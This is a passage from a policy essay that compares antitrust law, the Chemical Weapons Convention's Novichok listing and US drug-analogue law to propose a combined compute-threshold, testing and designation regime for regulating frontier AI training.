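Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it an offence to monopolise, or attempt to monopolise, any part of American interstate or foreign trade. Congress didn't define "monopolise", and courts now require proof that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals. A company that became a monopolist through a better product, good management or luck hasn't broken the law.

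Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, in much the same words as the founding treaty of 1957. Its examples of abuse include charging unfair prices and giving some customers worse terms than others in the same situation. It can therefore apply to a high price in itself, whereas American law generally lets a lawful monopolist charge what it likes.

Judges have added rough figures to both laws. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, an American appeals court said that 90 per cent of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful, and that 33 per cent was certainly too little. Since 1991, the EU's Court of Justice has presumed that a company with half a market is dominant, except in exceptional circumstances. Companies learned these figures only because regulators and rivals kept bringing cases.

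Lawyers still disagree about what the Sherman Act protects. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the Alcoa opinion, thought Congress passed the Act partly to preserve an economy of many small producers for its own sake. In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), Robert Bork argued that the Act's only legitimate goal was consumer welfare, and the Supreme Court adopted his phrase the following year. Courts came to focus on price, output and quality. In 2017 Lina Khan, who later led the Federal Trade Commission, argued that this focus missed the power Amazon had gained while keeping its prices low.

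Suppose one AI company accounts for 80 per cent of all model use, charges less than anyone else could, supplies the army and most government departments, and has excluded a rival. A court concerned with consumer welfare would ask whether customers now pay more or get a worse product, and might find no harm. A court concerned with keeping power dispersed would count the dependence of so many public bodies on one supplier as a harm in itself.

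Bork's followers reasonably worry about that second approach. In 1966 the Supreme Court used a separate law on mergers to block a merger between two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had 7.5 per cent of local sales. The Court was concerned about concentration, so it protected small shops even where shoppers might have gained from the merger. Consumer welfare gives judges something to measure, but it may exclude the political danger that many people fear from AI. If legislators want to guard against that danger, they should name it in the statute, because the courts changed the Sherman Act's purpose even though Congress hadn't changed the wording of section 2.

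There is no measure of monopoly comparable to the workplace death rate. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average markup of American companies over marginal cost had risen from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent. Other economists find much smaller increases when they count more overheads as costs. Even if the large estimate is right, some of the rise may reflect software and other products that are expensive to develop but cheap to copy.

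### Fourteen years of Google Shopping

Google's general search results displayed its own price-comparison service prominently and pushed competing services down the page. The dates below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice ruling on Google for abuse of dominance* and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024).

| Stage | Date | Time since the previous stage |
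|---|---|---|
| European Commission announces its investigation | 30 November 2010 | |
| Commission finds an abuse and fines Google €2.42 billion | 27 June 2017 | 6 years 7 months |
| General Court upholds the fine | 10 November 2021 | 4 years 4 months |
| Court of Justice dismisses the final appeal | 10 September 2024 | 2 years 10 months |

If the Commission had opened a case about GPT-4 on its release in March 2023 and taken as long as it did with Google, the last judgment would come in December 2036. This slightly overstates the practical delay, because Google had to change its conduct within 90 days of the 2017 decision, without waiting for the appeals. But by then rival services had spent more than six years under the old arrangement, and some may not have survived to benefit from the change.

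Even the final judgment didn't settle exactly when a dominant company may favour its own service. Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping* explains that such favouring doesn't break the law merely by itself. Google broke the law because its conduct, in the circumstances of that market, was discriminatory and went beyond competition on the merits. Google also argued that the Commission must examine whether its conduct could drive out equally efficient competitors, but it lost on this point too (Hammarskiöld, 2024). Sidley expects the judgment to help the Commission bring novel cases (*Google Shopping*, 2024). By then the EU had passed the Digital Markets Act, partly to set duties for the largest platforms without bringing a case like this against each one.

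American cases can be just as slow. The government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, when the personal computer was already changing the market. It sued Google over internet search in October 2020, won a ruling in August 2024, and waited another year for the judge to decide on remedies.

### Do the same conditions hold for frontier training?

General duties worked best in ordinary British workplaces. There, for the most part, inspectors knew the trade, similar cases recurred, officials could enter the site, and a single failure, however terrible for the victims, didn't threaten the whole country.

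| Condition | Ordinary workplaces | Banks before 2008 | Dominant companies | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert inspectors | Yes | Yes, but they neglected Northern Rock | Yes | Few |
| Repeated cases | Thousands a year | Many about sales, few about bank failure | Few | Few training runs, but many smaller incidents |
| Access to the site | By right | By right | Mainly to documents | Often by agreement |
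| Tolerable single failures | Usually | Not at large banks | Usually | Depends on the danger |

Expertise is the easiest condition for a government to improve, since it can hire people and pay them properly. Many of the people who can test frontier models work for developers or for small groups such as METR. The Factory Inspectorate had 141 years to learn its trade before Parliament enacted a general duty, but a new AI inspectorate would have to learn while the models changed.

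Repeated cases are harder to find. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 models a year near the frontier. If one in ten led to a legal dispute, courts would see about three cases every two years, each involving different technology. But incidents short of disaster are more common, and regulators could learn from losses of control like those in California's complaint against OpenAI, as offshore inspectors learn from gas leaks. Developers would have to report these incidents, including the ones that hurt nobody.

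A factory inspector can turn up unannounced. METR saw Anthropic's internal data only because the company agreed, and California says its subpoenas to OpenAI produced little. A statute could give inspectors the right to enter offices and examine logs and models before release. But inspectors had a right of entry to the Piper Alpha oil platform and missed what was wrong, so access would help only if inspectors had the time and skill to use it.

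Whether society can tolerate a single failure depends on the kind of failure. The Hugging Face attack did serious damage but apparently injured nobody, and it gave other developers a warning about isolating their test machines. A general duty could work reasonably well for failures like that, because courts and inspectors would have events to learn from. If a model helped somebody release a pathogen, the first case to clarify the duty might come after thousands of deaths. For hazards of that kind, British law requires operators to satisfy a regulator before they start. HSE could judge offshore safety cases against what it had learned from Piper Alpha, whereas an AI regulator would have to judge its first safety cases without a comparable accident to learn from.

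## What happens when a law combines a number with a general standard?

Lawmakers usually combine a number with a general standard in one of two ways. In one, the number determines who must report to the authorities, while the standard determines what is lawful. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, for example, but laundering $500 is still a crime. In the other, the number creates a presumption that evidence can rebut. EU competition law presumes that a company with half a market is dominant, but the company can try to prove otherwise.

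The effect of a badly chosen number depends on how the law uses it. If a reporting threshold is too high, the authorities know too little, but harmful conduct stays illegal. If a presumption starts at the wrong figure, the burden of proof falls on the wrong party.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses numbers for reporting and a standard for lawfulness. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a bomb. A few grams of nerve agent may fit a laboratory's stated purpose of developing an antidote, but a tonne would be hard to justify.

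Inspectors can't investigate the purpose of every toxic chemical in the world, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, with quantities attached:

| Chemicals | States declare sites that handle more than | Inspectors may visit sites that handle more than |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with little or no other use | Any amount, except under 100 g a year in some research laboratories | Any amount, at declared production sites |
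| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |

The last row covers chemicals that aren't on any of the lists. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for businesses, explains that inspectors visit the plants that make these chemicals because their versatile equipment could also make weapons.

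### Novichok before and after listing

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed, and it was on none of the treaty's lists. Using it was still illegal because Article II covers any toxic chemical used to harm people. Britain could therefore accuse Russia of breaking the treaty without waiting for an amendment. At Britain's request, an OPCW team took samples and confirmed which chemical it was.

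Routine inspection, however, did not yet cover the agent. A state that made a few kilograms of it, supposedly to test protective suits, had no duty to declare the laboratory or report transfers to other countries. The laboratory's output would also have been far below the 200-tonne threshold for inspecting plants that make unlisted chemicals. According to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), the declaration and inspection duties for the new agents began only when the amended list took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. OPCW laboratories also had little reference data for recognising such agents, and the organisation added some to its database after the listing.

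The delay came partly from a dispute about how broad the list should be. Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of molecules. Even a partial count of the molecules in these families came to about 300 billion possible structures. Russia proposed a much narrower set and objected that the broad families might include substances of fairly low toxicity. In November 2019 the treaty's members adopted both proposals, except for one group of chemicals on Russia's list.

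In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. The agent combined features of two listed groups but was not on the list. Kelle, a former OPCW official, concludes that no list will ever be complete. The general prohibition also covered this agent, so changing its structure gave whoever used it no legal defence.

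Enforcing the prohibition was harder. The treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory at 12 hours' notice. According to the British guide, no state had ever requested one. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states sent Russia formal questions about the Navalny poisoning. Kelle writes that Russia replied with a long set of documents that didn't address the questions, and the states did not demand an inspection. Such an inspection amounts to a public accusation, and he thought one would further polarise the treaty's members without necessarily proving who was responsible.

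An AI law with a similar structure would keep dangerous training unlawful while officials argued over the threshold. That matters more for AI than for chemicals. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it falls about twelvefold in 27 months.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 uses numbers as presumptions. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose online services many businesses need in order to reach their customers. To be a gatekeeper, a company must meet three general requirements. The General Court (2024), the EU's second-highest court, set out the figures from which the Act presumes each one:

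| General requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year; the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

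The EU already had a general standard in its competition law, and the Google Shopping case was in its twelfth year when the Digital Markets Act passed. According to the General Court, the legislature found that competition law didn't deal with the problem satisfactorily, because authorities could act only after the event and each case required a long investigation of complex facts. It also found that the law didn't cover companies that controlled access to customers without being dominant in the legal sense. Under the new Act, the European Commission designated ByteDance, which owns TikTok, as a gatekeeper about two months after the company submitted its figures.

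A company can still argue that it isn't a gatekeeper despite its size, but the Act requires the Commission to disregard arguments about how to define the market or whether the company's conduct is efficient. Otherwise, each rebuttal could have turned into the kind of competition case the Act was meant to avoid.

Some rebuttals succeed. In February 2024, after investigations lasting about five months, the Commission decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's search engine Bing. Both had enough users to trigger the presumption. Apple argued that businesses made little use of iMessage to reach customers, and Microsoft pointed out that Bing was small compared with Google.

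ByteDance had a weaker case. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. The company's EU turnover was below the €7.5 billion threshold, but its market value was above the alternative threshold of €75 billion. ByteDance argued that most of this value came from China, that many TikTok users also used rival services, and that it was a challenger whose features Meta and Google's parent company had copied. The Commission rejected these arguments without opening a full investigation.

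The General Court upheld that decision in July 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a press release on the judgment, explains that TikTok might have been a challenger in 2018 but had quickly grown to half the size of either Facebook or Instagram, despite competing products. The judges found errors in the Commission's reasoning, but none that affected the result. ByteDance appealed, and the EU's highest court heard the case in May 2026, according to Reuters' *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (2026).

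The Digital Markets Act allows a rebuttal only "exceptionally", with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The General Court took this to mean that the arguments must do so with "a high degree of plausibility", so raising doubts isn't enough. The EU AI Act also allows a rebuttal only "exceptionally" and with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, so a developer should probably expect a similarly high standard.

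The Commission can also designate a service that falls short of the figures. Apple's iPadOS had slightly too few users to trigger the presumption, but the Commission designated it in April 2024, after an investigation of nearly eight months. The Commission had opened that investigation on the day it designated ByteDance, so without the presumption ByteDance's designation might have taken nearly eight months longer.

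### Drugs that are almost on the list

American drug law is a harsher test of general standards, because people can go to prison for misjudging them. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists drugs in five schedules. Chemists got around the lists by slightly altering a drug's molecule, which could leave its effect much the same. Congress responded in 1986 with the Analogue Act, which treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it and it is "substantially similar" to a drug in Schedule I or II. It must be similar in chemical structure and also in either its actual effect or the effect the seller claims or intends.

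Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado held that the Act was too vague to apply to a drug called AET, because expert chemists disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough to that of a listed drug. Most other courts have upheld the Act.

The Supreme Court considered what a seller must know in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). In 2011 Stephen McFadden had supplied "bath salts", powders that people took as stimulants, to a video shop in Virginia. The packets were labeled "not for human consumption", and the ingredients weren't yet on the schedules. The trial judge told the jury it could convict him if he had knowingly distributed a substance with effects like those of a listed drug and had intended people to consume it.

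The Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough. Prosecutors could prove that McFadden knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was. Or they could show that he knew what the substance was and which features made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. McFadden had argued that the Act would otherwise be too vague. The Court replied that requiring proof of knowledge reduced that problem, and sent the case back to the lower court.

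The catch-all clause gives reasonable notice to a dealer who knows he is selling a near copy of an illegal drug, but much less to an honest chemist who wants to know in advance whether a new compound is similar enough to be covered. A knowledge requirement protects the chemist from conviction but doesn't settle whether the compound is covered.

A law that reserves its harshest penalties for knowing violations would give developers a reason not to test their models for dangerous abilities, because a developer that never tested could truthfully claim not to know about them. Such a law therefore needs a separate duty to test.

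Drug law has another tool that gives clearer notice. Since 1984, the government has been able to list a dangerous new drug temporarily without completing the usual procedure. In October 2011, a few months after McFadden's sales, it listed several bath-salt ingredients this way, so sellers could look them up from then on.

### A combined law for AI training

Here is one way to combine these pieces. The numbers are illustrative, and the law would need a rule for counting compute that included reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

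> (1) A developer shall register before it starts a training run above 10^24 FLOP, or once it and its affiliates have spent $100 million on AI research and development in a year, and shall then report all its significant models, including those it uses only internally. (2) A registered developer shall run the regulator's tests during training, after each later stage and before anyone uses the model. If a model reaches a published danger level, the developer shall guard its weights, isolate the machines it runs on, and have the regulator accept a safety case before training it further or using it. For a run above 10^26 FLOP, the duties to guard and isolate apply from the first day unless the developer shows that the model cannot reach a danger level. (3) The regulator may impose the same duties on any other model if evidence shows that it could contribute to mass casualties or escape human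 control. It shall give written reasons, and the duties begin when the developer receives them. (4) By 1 March each year, the regulator shall confirm or change every number and test above and publish its evidence. If it misses that date, the registration threshold falls to a third of its previous level.

Clause 1 sets a numerical threshold for reporting, as the chemical weapons treaty does. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000, so most hobbyists and university laboratories would be exempt. Some harmless companies would have to register, but filling in a short form is little work. A regulator worried about concentrated power could also use the form to ask who controls the developer and who can run its models without a second person's approval.

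Clause 2 bases the expensive duties on tested capability, and adds a presumption for very large training runs because test results come too late to protect the weights from the start. Clause 3, the catch-all, doesn't depend on purpose, unlike Article II of the treaty, because a developer may intend a model for medical research and still produce one that can help design a pathogen. It also avoids the honest chemist's problem, because a developer has no duties under the clause until it receives a letter.

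The automatic cut in clause 4 is meant to make the regulator act, but it would be a poor long-term policy. After three missed deadlines, the registration threshold would be about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If chips kept getting cheaper at the rate given earlier, a run of that size would cost less than $10,000, and the regulator would have to register students. No legislature can keep lowering a compute threshold forever to match better algorithms. At some point the regulator would have to publish evidence for leaving the threshold unchanged and rely more on spending, tests and designation.

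### Three test cases

Suppose a start-up with a $20 million budget trains an efficient small model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. California's current law doesn't cover the start-up, and the EU's stricter duties would apply only if the Commission designated the model. Under the combined law, the start-up would register before training, and the stricter duties would begin if the tests were good enough to detect the ability.

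If the start-up reaches the same ability with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, it doesn't have to register. A company that spent $800 million a year would already have registered, whatever the size of the run. The regulator will probably learn about the start-up's model only after release. It can then designate the model, which works if customers use it through the start-up's own servers but comes too late if the start-up has published the weights. The legislature could narrow this gap, but not close it completely, by also requiring registration for models trained on the outputs of a model known to be dangerous.

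A large harmless model is an easier case. A company that trains a weather model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has to register, and the presumption in clause 2 applies, but the company can rebut it by showing that the model takes in atmospheric measurements and produces only forecasts. The rebuttals for iMessage and Bing took about five months. If the company had to leave 10,000 rented chips idle for that long, at $1.80 an hour each, it would lose about $65 million. Clause 2 lets the run go ahead in the meantime as long as the company guards the weights and isolates the machines. These precautions are unnecessary for a harmless model, but they cost much less than the delay would.

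In the third case, an established developer secretly trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP for its own use. The law plainly applies, since none of its duties depends on a release, so the difficulty is detecting the run. It would occupy 50,000 chips at full speed for about 116 days, which would be hard to hide from a competent auditor. The developer has already had to register because of its spending, so the regulator has a reason to examine its accounts, electricity use and computing logs.

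A smaller secret project would be much easier to hide. The developer could add 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a model it had already reported, which would occupy 10,000 chips for about six days and might look like routine work. Finding it would require giving inspectors access to the company's logs and protecting employees who report it.

The history of challenge inspections suggests that visits shouldn't depend on an accusation. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the OPCW chooses which ordinary Schedule 3 plants to inspect at random, with some weighting for factors such as geography, according to the text published by FAS, an American scientists' group. An AI regulator could choose data centres in a similar way, so that a visit implied no suspicion. This would help little if the secret model belonged to the government that appointed the inspectors.

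### The case against

The combined law is complicated because a developer has to watch two registration thresholds, a set of tests, a presumption and the possibility of a letter, all of which may change every March. Kelle describes a similar problem with the chemical schedules, where officials who aren't chemists may be unable to tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family. The burden here would fall mainly on large developers, since a small one can check the two registration thresholds in a few minutes. But the small developer will have less certainty than under a plain compute threshold, because the regulator might still designate its model.

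The law also gives officials broad discretion to choose the tests, judge the safety cases and decide which models to designate. A government could use those powers against a company it disliked, and the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how quickly officials can take a model off the market with a letter. Written reasons and court review would make such abuse harder, but they wouldn't make the regulator act against a company it favored. To address that, the legislature could let state attorneys general and independent researchers petition for a designation, and require the regulator to answer within 60 days.

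Officials may also fail to use their discretion. They and the companies they regulate tend to concentrate on what the numbers cover, since that is where the forms and deadlines are. Kelle thought the general purpose criterion still needed attention after two decades, and urged the treaty's members to reaffirm it. An AI regulator with a thousand registered runs to process might rarely look for a dangerous model below the threshold.

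Delay is the hardest objection to answer. Developers would wait for test results and for decisions on their safety cases, and could spend years contesting a designation. ByteDance's final appeal was heard two years and eight months after its designation. The courts refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, which is the right approach if the danger is real. But a frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so a wrongly designated developer could win its case long after the model had become worthless.
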